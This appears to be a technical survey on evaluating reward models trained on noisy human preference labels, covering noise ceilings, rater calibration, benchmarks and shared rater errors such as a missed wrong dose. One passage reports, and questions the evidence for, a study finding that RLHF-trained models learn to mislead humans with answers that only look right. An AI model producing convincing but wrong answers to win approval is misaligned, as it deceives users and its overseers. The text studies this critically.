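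Correcting the average does not restore the lost precision. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork calculated how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label when testing a classifier. In the example with η = 0.8, it takes nearly four. They assume that the error rate is known and that the labels' errors are independent of the classifier's.

That independence fails if raters and reward models both make more errors on close pairs. Sun and colleagues consider it more realistic for raters to mislabel close pairs more often, and they simulate raters with an accuracy of σ(βΔ) instead of a fixed error rate. With the same three utility gaps as before and γ = 1, one reward model might misorder only the closest third of pairs, and another only the widest third.

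| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Observed pair accuracy | After the fixed-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the closest third | 67% | 71% | 93% |
| Wrong on the widest third | 67% | 44% | 38% |

If the labels had a fixed error rate with the same ceiling, both models would score 58%, and the correction would give 67% for each. When errors depend on the gap, the correction makes one model look nearly perfect and the other worse than guessing.

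Pair accuracy gives more weight to pairs with wide gaps. A correctly ordered pair raises the expected score above one half by σ(γ|Δ|) − ½, and a wrongly ordered pair lowers it by the same amount. In the example, the third of pairs with the widest gaps carries 62% of the total weight, and the third with the narrowest gaps carries 7%. Because of this weighting, pair accuracy does not estimate the share of pairs in the right order, and correcting it with a single error rate does not solve the problem. A developer may still want the weighting, since mistakes on wide gaps usually matter more.

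Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when AI raters marked answers from two chatbots. The correction for rater errors divides by J, the share of right answers that the rater accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1. If both shares equal η, J is 2η − 1. When a rater's J differs between the chatbots, using the same correction for both introduces a bias, and a small J makes that bias larger.

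On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when marking one chatbot's answers and 0.38 when marking the other's. In one of the subjects Fiedler tested, applying the same correction to both chatbots gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one chatbot and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction produced more bias than no correction. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each chatbot, with a confidence interval for the difference, before using a shared correction.

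### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes the log-likelihood but not the pair accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. The table shows a reward model with perfect utilities, tested on raters with γ = 0.5 and the same three gaps. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which is 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%.

| Scores multiplied by | Pair accuracy | Loss | Predicted win rate at a gap of 3 |
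|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 0.610 | 81.8% |
| 1 | 65.5% | 0.660 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 0.894 | 99.8% |

The actual win rate at a gap of 3 is 81.8%, so multiplying the scores by the raters' sensitivity gives calibrated predictions. Responses predicted to win 82% of the time do win that often. Doubling the scores makes the model so overconfident that it has a higher loss than guessing would, though its pair accuracy is still perfect for these raters.

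Multiplying each rater's predicted gaps by a positive personal sensitivity also leaves pair accuracy unchanged, so we can't use pair accuracy to check whether we have estimated the sensitivities well. A negative sensitivity would reverse the predicted order for that rater, and a bias towards one of the responses could change it too. Rater parameters can also improve pair accuracy by changing the utilities, but only if we estimate both together during training rather than adding the parameters to a finished reward model.

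Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure gap sizes separately from order. It is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps. A value of 1 means the predicted sizes are right up to a change of scale, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about size. All three rows of the table would score 1. The measure ignores which response is ahead, so it has to be paired with an accuracy measure. Computing it exactly also requires true utilities, which only simulations provide.

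### Calibrating a reward model for each rater

*PEBS* (2026) tested this kind of rescaling on the PRISM conversations, using the raters' scores from 0 to 100. Its base reward model matched 64.0% of the preferences of people whose labels it had not seen in training. The method then fits a straight line for each rater j,

score = α_j × reward + β_j + error.

The slope α_j measures how strongly rater j's scores respond to the reward, much as sensitivity does for choices, and the offset β_j measures how generous the rater is. Partial pooling pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The table shows the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 1,394 raters.

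| Calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last row is 8.58% lower than the second, with a 95% interval of 7.59% to 9.42%. Pair accuracy was 0.6834 both before and after, and the paper proves it can't change if every slope is positive. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the result.

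The offsets produced most of the improvement. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. The offsets helped even when the reward scores were shuffled so that the scores carried no information. A rater's general severity cancels out of comparisons, so most of this gain would disappear if the raters had only compared answers.

Rater slopes don't cancel in a comparison, and the loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7% on average. The median change was close to zero, so the benefit came from a minority of raters. The paper links this benefit to raters with unusual offsets, but an offset adds the same amount to both answers and cancels when they are compared, so those raters' slopes must have made the difference.

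In stricter tests, the gain fell to 7.55% when the method predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones. It fell to 5.88% when the method predicted scores for whole conversations it had not used, compared with 8.13% for P-GenRM, a competing method that groups similar users. With three scores per rater, the method did worse than a single line for all raters, and it needed five to do better. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Pulling unusual raters towards the average may be especially harmful if they belong to groups with few people in the data.

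Raters' recorded characteristics were a poor substitute for their own scores. Of six characteristics, including age, education and fluency in English, only gender was clearly associated with the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

The method reduced the error with all three base reward models that the paper tried on PRISM and on a set of harm ratings. It was much less dependable on HelpSteer2, where the paper had no rater identities and instead treated five scored qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained only on coherence scores, the method had these effects on the error for coherence:

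| Base model | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% |

The paper does not count the Mistral result as a clear gain, because it comes from one run and has a wide interval. With reward models trained on verbosity scores instead, the error for coherence fell by 42–43% for all four base models. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer, which may have left too little variation to fit a line. These failures show that a developer should check the calibration again after changing the base model. They don't show that the method fails for particular raters, because the paper tested it on five qualities rather than five people.

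### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks take their labels from people's preferences, and others from an outside standard of correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes benchmarks of both kinds. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has 16,038 pairs that test alignment with human preferences and 2,555 prompts whose answers a computer can check. JudgeBench has 620 pairs that test factual and logical correctness. The preference labels have a noise ceiling well below 100%, whereas a perfect model should score close to 100% on the correctness labels, apart from errors in the benchmark.

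In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly test for correctness because preferences are subjective. In five of the six subjects, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions. These scores look low compared with pairwise accuracies because a model fails a prompt if it scores even one wrong response above the good one. A model that picks the good response 84% of the time scores it above a randomly chosen wrong one between 84% and 95% of the time.

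The sixth subject, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among the right ones. Ties is therefore a rare test of relative gap sizes on real text. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't affect the result.

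RM-Bench divides its comparisons into easy, normal and hard. Among the results listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the best model averaged 82.6%, with 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 42.1% on the hard comparisons. Random label errors pull a score towards 50% but not below it, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong answers on those comparisons.

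Scores on human votes are usually lower. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on votes between anonymous chatbots, leaving out ties.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Without repeated votes, we don't know the noise ceiling for any of these subjects. But it can't be much lower than the better model's score, so noise doesn't explain why the public model matched only 57.3% of the votes on coding.

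A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't always produce a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new version of RewardBench are good predictors of answer quality when the reward model picks the best of several chatbot answers. For training a chatbot, they found that the reward model should also come from the same family of language models as the chatbot, or performance can drop significantly.

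### Raters chosen for agreeing with the reward

Giving less weight to unreliable raters can make a test more precise, but not if we judge their reliability by how often they agree with the reward model under test. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer answer 90% of the time, and the other 40% prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time. A reward model that always favours the longer answer has a pair accuracy of 58% on their labels. If we drop every rater who disagrees with it most of the time, its pair accuracy rises to 90%. The same procedure also raises the pair accuracy of a reward model that always favours the shorter answer from 42% to 90%.

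The procedure raises the reward model's pair accuracy even when the labels contain no information. If every rater labels 20 pairs by coin toss, keeping only the raters who agree with the model on more than half of the pairs raises its accuracy from 50% to about 61%.

Weighting individual labels can cause the same problem less visibly. Under Crowd-BT with η = 0.9, a label that contradicts a lead of 4 has a 14% chance of being unreversed, compared with 99.8% for a label that agrees with it. With these probabilities as weights, each contradiction counts about a seventh as much as each agreement. Multiplying all the scores by ten would reduce the contradictions' weights almost to zero, and the weighted accuracy would approach 100% without any change in the order of the responses. These weights can be useful in training, but the weights used in a test should not depend on the reward model being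 tested.

One alternative is to check whether raters agree with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this for preferences because an expert may disagree with a careful rater for good reasons. Their raters, like those in BBQ, judge a fraction q of the pairs carefully and toss a coin for the rest. If careful judgment favours the first response with probability p, the rater gives the same answer twice with probability

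½ + ½q²(2p − 1)².

With p = 0.9, a rater who is always careful gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, and one who is careful half the time does so 58% of the time. Because this rate also depends on p, all raters should repeat the same pairs, or pairs that are about equally difficult. Otherwise, raters with closer pairs will look careless. Self-consistency doesn't detect a stable bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, so the test also needs some pairs whose correct order is known from another source.

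That source should be independent of the reward model too. For their factual questions, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, and they checked a sample by hand. If a reward model shares a misconception with both language models, the benchmark could count its mistake as correct.

### Running the evaluation

A developer who has several labels from each rater can combine these precautions as follows.

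1. Set aside some raters and prompts before training. Use part of each new rater's labels to estimate that rater's parameters, and the rest for the test. To predict how the reward model will do for people who have never given a label, use the average sensitivity instead. The split should keep related labels together, since the gain in *PEBS* shrank by almost a third when it held out whole conversations.

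2. Estimate the rater parameters without the reward model under test, from repeated pairs, known answers or a separate model of the shared utilities. When comparing two reward models, use the same rater parameters for both. Each may have its own overall multiplier, fitted to the calibration labels, because their units are arbitrary.

3. Repeat a sample of pairs with the same raters and with different ones. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reversed order, and their average ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check whether people noticed. In a test of preferences, such pairs would show how often raters claim to see a difference that isn't there.

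4. Report pair accuracy beside the range for the noise ceiling, and report log-likelihood with and without the rater parameters. Check calibration by grouping labels with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's prediction with its actual win rate. It also helps to give pair accuracy separately for lopsided and evenly split pairs. The split should come from other raters' votes, because sorting pairs by the reward model's own scores would hide its confident mistakes.

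5. Calculate intervals by resampling whole raters and whole prompts, because labels from the same rater or on the same prompt are not independent. Fiedler resamples the calibration and test labels separately, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both.

Two reward models should be scored on the same labels, because then only the pairs they order differently affect the comparison. Suppose 1,000 pairs have one label each, all from different raters, and the models disagree on 100 of them. If the first model matches the label on 60 of those 100, its pair accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than the second's, with a standard error of 1 point. If each model had a separate set of 1,000 labels and scored around 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance.

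## When the model of the raters is wrong

Suppose a developer has done all of this. The rater model predicts held-out labels well, the estimated sensitivities are high, and the reward model's pair accuracy is just below the noise ceiling. The developer would like to conclude that the reward matches what people want. That follows only if five more things are true:

- Each rater type has one utility function, and it stays the same from one comparison to the next.
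- Raters make their errors independently of one another.
- The noise has the form that the model assumes.
- Raters can see the features of a response that matter.
- Raters' choices reveal what they would prefer after thinking it over.

Pair accuracy measures only how well the reward predicts labels, so several of these premises can fail without lowering it.

### One utility function per type

Raters who disagree may be answering different questions. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as response style or an underspecified task. If a user asks for a poem about autumn without giving a length, one rater may want a haiku and another a ballad. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), some raters wanted a professional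 tone and others a casual one, and when both answers were flawed, one rater might object to missing information and another to misinformation.

A mixture model can represent different types of raters, such as those who always like a casual tone. It doesn't work for someone who reads an ambiguous prompt one way today and another way tomorrow, because that rater has no single utility function to estimate, even though fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the labels will produce one.

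Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited labels this fit finds the utilities whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs in the data. The average weights each pair by how often it appears. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

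The weighting can determine the ranking. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time.

| Comparison | True share | Prediction, all pairs equally common | Prediction, A–B ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the three utilities are equal. When A–B is ten times as common, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, and gets two pairs wrong. If B–C were the common pair instead, B would come first. More labels in the same proportions would only make the evaluation "more confidently wrong", as Xu and colleagues put it.

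Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items with utilities between −1 and 1. They generated some labels from a Bradley-Terry model and others from choice probabilities that no Bradley-Terry model can match, chosen so that both sets of labels should give the same fitted utilities. With 131,072 labels, the typical error in the utilities was 0.10 for the Bradley-Terry labels and 0.07 for the others. But the average error in the choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry labels and 6.6 for the others. The fitted utilities can therefore converge as labels accumulate even when the model doesn't fit.

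They also say that Bradley-Terry is safe if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are statistically independent. A data set in which every preferred response is an edited copy of the rejected one violates this condition, and they treat such violations as a warning. But a violation doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If a platform never compares A with C, the winner and the loser are not independent, even if every rater follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

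The fit depends on which pairs the data contain, so it may not carry over to other pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.2%, and the others scored between 74.0% and 78.4%. The two lowest-scoring models were trained on data sets that focus on safety and cover few of the differences that matter in the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

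### The form of the noise

Dumoulin and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about how raters choose can produce a badly tuned language model. Even a small error in modeling raters' choices can cause a large error in their estimated utilities. Suppose raters reverse 5% of their labels and we fit Bradley-Terry without allowing for it. At the true utilities, the model's choice probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points. But if we estimate each pair separately, a true utility gap of 1 is estimated as 0.89, a gap of 3 as 2.28, and a gap of 6 as 2.90. The estimates preserve the order but lose most of the difference between a large gap and a very large one.

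Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how large an error in the inferred reward can result from a wrong model of the person. They inferred rewards from demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, rather than from comparisons. Their first result is that, for any data set with continuous actions and any assumed model of the person, there is a true model arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

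The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, so that these actions mean something different from what the learner assumes. Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a precisely unhelpful way. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

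expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed models,

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues tested how the assumed model of people affects the inferred reward, using small navigation puzzles and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Ten people played Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. Hong and colleagues are therefore optimistic that better models of people will lead to better rewards.

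The optimism applies only partly to comparisons. For a single Bradley-Terry label, the curvature with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so a guarantee of this kind would be weakest for wide gaps, where the unmodelled reversals did the most damage.

Raters' errors may also depend on the content of the responses. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on simulated control tasks, using label errors correlated with particular features of the behaviour. In some settings, the performance of a leading noise-robust method deteriorated significantly. Such methods look for labels that conflict with the rest, so errors are harder to detect when they all follow the same feature and agree with one another.

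### A factual error that every rater misses

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that raters' personal deviations are independent. If all raters instead share a bias, its effect on the labels looks like a difference in quality.

Suppose ten raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. In every pair, one answer looks better by 2 units of utility, and each rater has a sensitivity of 1.5, so each picks the better-looking answer σ(3) ≈ 95% of the time. In 200 of the pairs, the better-looking answer gives a wrong dose, and none of the raters notices. The wrong dose should lower that answer's utility by 5, so the other answer is really better by 3. A reward model trained on these labels learns how good the answers look to the raters.

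| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 91% |
| Estimated sensitivity of every rater | 1.5 |
| Noise ceiling | 95% |
| Pair accuracy of the reward model | 95% |
| Pairs in the right order, all 1,000 | 80% |
| Pairs in the right order, wrong-dose pairs | 0% |

A developer who sees only the labels can calculate the first four rows but not the last two.

Suppose we add a pharmacist who knows the correct doses and also has a sensitivity of 1.5. The pharmacist picks the better-looking answer 95% of the time on the 800 sound pairs but only 1% of the time on the wrong-dose pairs, or 76% overall. If we keep the utilities estimated from the other ten raters, the pharmacist's estimated sensitivity is log(0.764/0.236)/2 = 0.59. This is the lowest of the eleven, even though the pharmacist is the only rater who judged every pair by its true quality. The methods of Huang and colleagues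 and Hosseini and colleagues would give a similar result, because both evaluate each rater against estimates inferred from all the raters' labels.

Hiring more raters like the first ten would not help, and hiring raters with different knowledge helps only if someone looks at where they disagree. About 198 of the pharmacist's 236 disagreements with the reward model are on wrong-dose pairs, whereas a careless rater's would be spread over all the pairs.

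### Answers that are hard to check

Most people would miss a wrong dose, so the error depends more on the question than on any particular rater. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) estimates each rater's chance of reversing the true order. To allow for such errors, an extended version lets that chance vary with the pair.

Reliability-aware preference learning, or RAPL (2025), applies the idea to language models by estimating the reliability of each judgment and using the estimates to weight the training of the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, sets out the same approach. Raters may lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer properly, so reward models often give more weight to length, or agreement with the user, than to factual correctness. The paper adjusts the Bradley-Terry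 formula for how well a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods.

One such adjustment lets the sensitivity depend on the comparison, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did for expertise. Suppose the accurate answer wins only 60% of comparisons in which accuracy is hard to check, while the longer answer wins 73% of comparisons in which only length differs. Ordinary Bradley-Terry gives accuracy a weight of 0.41 and length a weight of 1, so it scores a long wrong answer above a short right one. If we know the sensitivity is 0.2 on the hard comparisons and 1 on the others, the weight on accuracy becomes 0.41/0.2 = 2.0, and the short right answer scores higher.

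The labels determine only the product of sensitivity and gap, so the sensitivity of 0.2 has to come from another source. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 method by Singhal and others used signals such as clicks and time spent, or a model's prediction of how hard the comparison was. The adjustment also assumes that raters are right more often than not. If the accurate answer won only 40% of the hard comparisons, dividing by 0.2 would change its value from −0.41 to −2.0. The adjustment therefore helps when raters are unsure, but makes the estimate worse when an error fools most of them.

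A more flexible model gives every comparison its own chance of being reversed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) adapts DPO to reversals that depend on the comparison, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability weight for each label. Such a model can fit any reward to any label by treating the label as reversed. The reliability-weighted method therefore penalises departures from full reliability, and it relies on most comparisons being reliable. In the medical example, it would have little basis for down-weighting the labels on the wrong-dose pairs, because they fit the learned reward perfectly.

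Training a chatbot on such a reward could make hidden errors more common, since the reward would favor answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports this effect, but the evidence is disputed. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* points out that the experiment truncated about 35% of the programming prompts before giving them to the model and limited its answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read, whether or not training on human feedback generally has that effect.

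### Choices and considered preferences

Raters may see everything relevant and still choose something they wouldn't stand by. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without having a real opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that this is common in the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment, and that researchers should check whether labels measure a preference at all before deciding how to combine them.

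Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference exists but that cognitive bias can obscure it. One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Their method asks a language model for the probability D that bias influenced a label, and sets the sensitivity for that label to

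β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 gets 0.95. They tested it on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. By default, the simulated raters preferred the biased answer to the right one three times out of four. Language models trained with the adjustment were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than those trained without it, and their performance on unrelated tasks did not fall.

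The method can overrule a three-to-one majority because D depends on which answer the rater chose. Labels for the biased answer get a low sensitivity, β_b, and labels for the right answer get a high one, β_t. When the reward gap is zero, the three biased labels contribute a gradient of 3β_b/2 toward the biased answer, and the one correct label contributes β_t/2 toward the right answer. The right answer gets the higher reward if β_t is more than three times β_b. If β depended only on the question, the two values would be equal and the biased answer would always get the higher reward.

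The language model that detects bias decides what counts as bias, and the raters' labels can't correct its mistakes. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to reverse the detector's scores where they pointed the wrong way. Labelling examples is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. For a question of tone or tact, a detector might classify an unusual taste as a bias, and it isn't clear what labelled examples would show otherwise.

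### Tests that use only raters' answers

A developer can still catch many failures by examining the labels and asking raters a few more questions.

| Test | Premises it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles among three responses | One utility function | Any error that leaves a consistent order |
| Residuals by rater and topic | One utility function; form of the noise | Errors that the reward has absorbed |
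| Error rate on obvious pairs | Form of the noise | Errors on pairs that are hard to check |
| Repeated questions | One utility function; considered preference, in part | Stable mistakes |

Three equally good responses produce a cycle in the majority votes a quarter of the time by chance, so a cycle alone is weak evidence against the model. If the true shares are 60%, each of the three pairs needs about 100 labels to put its majority two standard errors from an even split. A stricter test, which also checks the assumed form of the noise, is whether the odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and a reliable figure of 75% would contradict the model even without a cycle.

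A residual is the difference between what a rater chose and what the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will choose the higher-reward response on 80% of 100 legal questions, but the rater does so on only 62%. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But 50 raters and 20 topics give 1,000 average residuals, one for each rater and topic, and about 45 will be more than two standard errors from zero by chance, so only larger discrepancies deserve attention. Another clue that the model is wrong, according to the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, is high variance in the distributional model's scores.

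If two raters' residuals on the same pairs are correlated, both may be responding to something the reward leaves out. In the medical example, the ten raters' residuals would be uncorrelated, because the learned reward already does not penalize wrong doses.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies the use of obvious pairs as catch trials for monitoring raters. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14%. More importantly, all ten raters in the medical example would pass, because obvious pairs only test differences that are easy to see.

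They would also pass a test that repeats questions, each giving the same answer 91% of the time. Repetition can expose a preference that a rater makes up each time. But if the question's wording creates the preference, the rater may give the same answer whenever the wording is the same, so some repeats should phrase the question differently.

Another check is to compare a reward model's reasons for a choice with those that people gave, as *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does. A language model does the matching, and a weak one gave almost the same scores as a strong one. This check can catch a reward model that picks the right answer for the wrong reason, but not an error that people also missed, because it won't appear in their reasons.

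### Evidence from outside the labels

None of these tests can show that raters noticed what matters, that they don't all make the same mistakes, or that they would stand by their choices. To check these things, a developer needs to compare the reward with something other than the raters' ordinary judgments.

Expert checks are the most direct way to find missed errors, and they don't have to be large. If 20% of pairs contain a wrong dose, a random sample of 14 pairs has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, a 95% chance requires about 300 pairs. The sample should be random or concentrate on answers the reward model scores highly. Choosing pairs on which raters disagree would miss the errors they all overlook. The experts should have sources at hand and not see the raters' labels, or they may repeat the raters' mistakes.

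A computer can check the answers to some questions. Frick, Li and colleagues report in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that the correctness half of PPE includes 32 answers to each prompt. A reward model that predicts people's preferences well but judges these answers badly may have learned to favor answers that only look right.

A third option is to create responses whose relative quality is known in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this for legal work, where better answers tend to be longer because they cover more exceptions and details. To separate length from quality, it regenerated the worse answer to be longer than the better one, and had returning raters judge 300 such pairs.

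To test whether raters stand by their first choices, one design gives them the same pairs again with more time and a search engine, while a control group simply repeats the task. The control group is needed because some answers change by chance, and if most raters chose the longer answer at first, most chance changes will be to the shorter one. Suppose 20% of 200 choices switch to the shorter answer after deliberation, compared with 8% of 200 in the control group. The difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so deliberation has probably changed what raters prefer. If the reward model predicts the first choices better than the later ones, it has learned a preference that raters give up after deliberation.

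Later outcomes can reveal problems that neither raters nor experts anticipated. A developer could randomly assign users one of two answers and check a month later whether the code still runs, or whether the user still thinks the advice was good. Outcomes arrive late, and because they depend on much besides the answer, detecting small differences takes many users. They also provide little information about individual raters. Liu and colleagues call a trained model's performance a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort, because training mixes everyone's labels. An outcome that is easy to record may also not be the one people care about. For example, a user who comes back every day may have found the chatbot helpful, or may still be looking for an answer that works.
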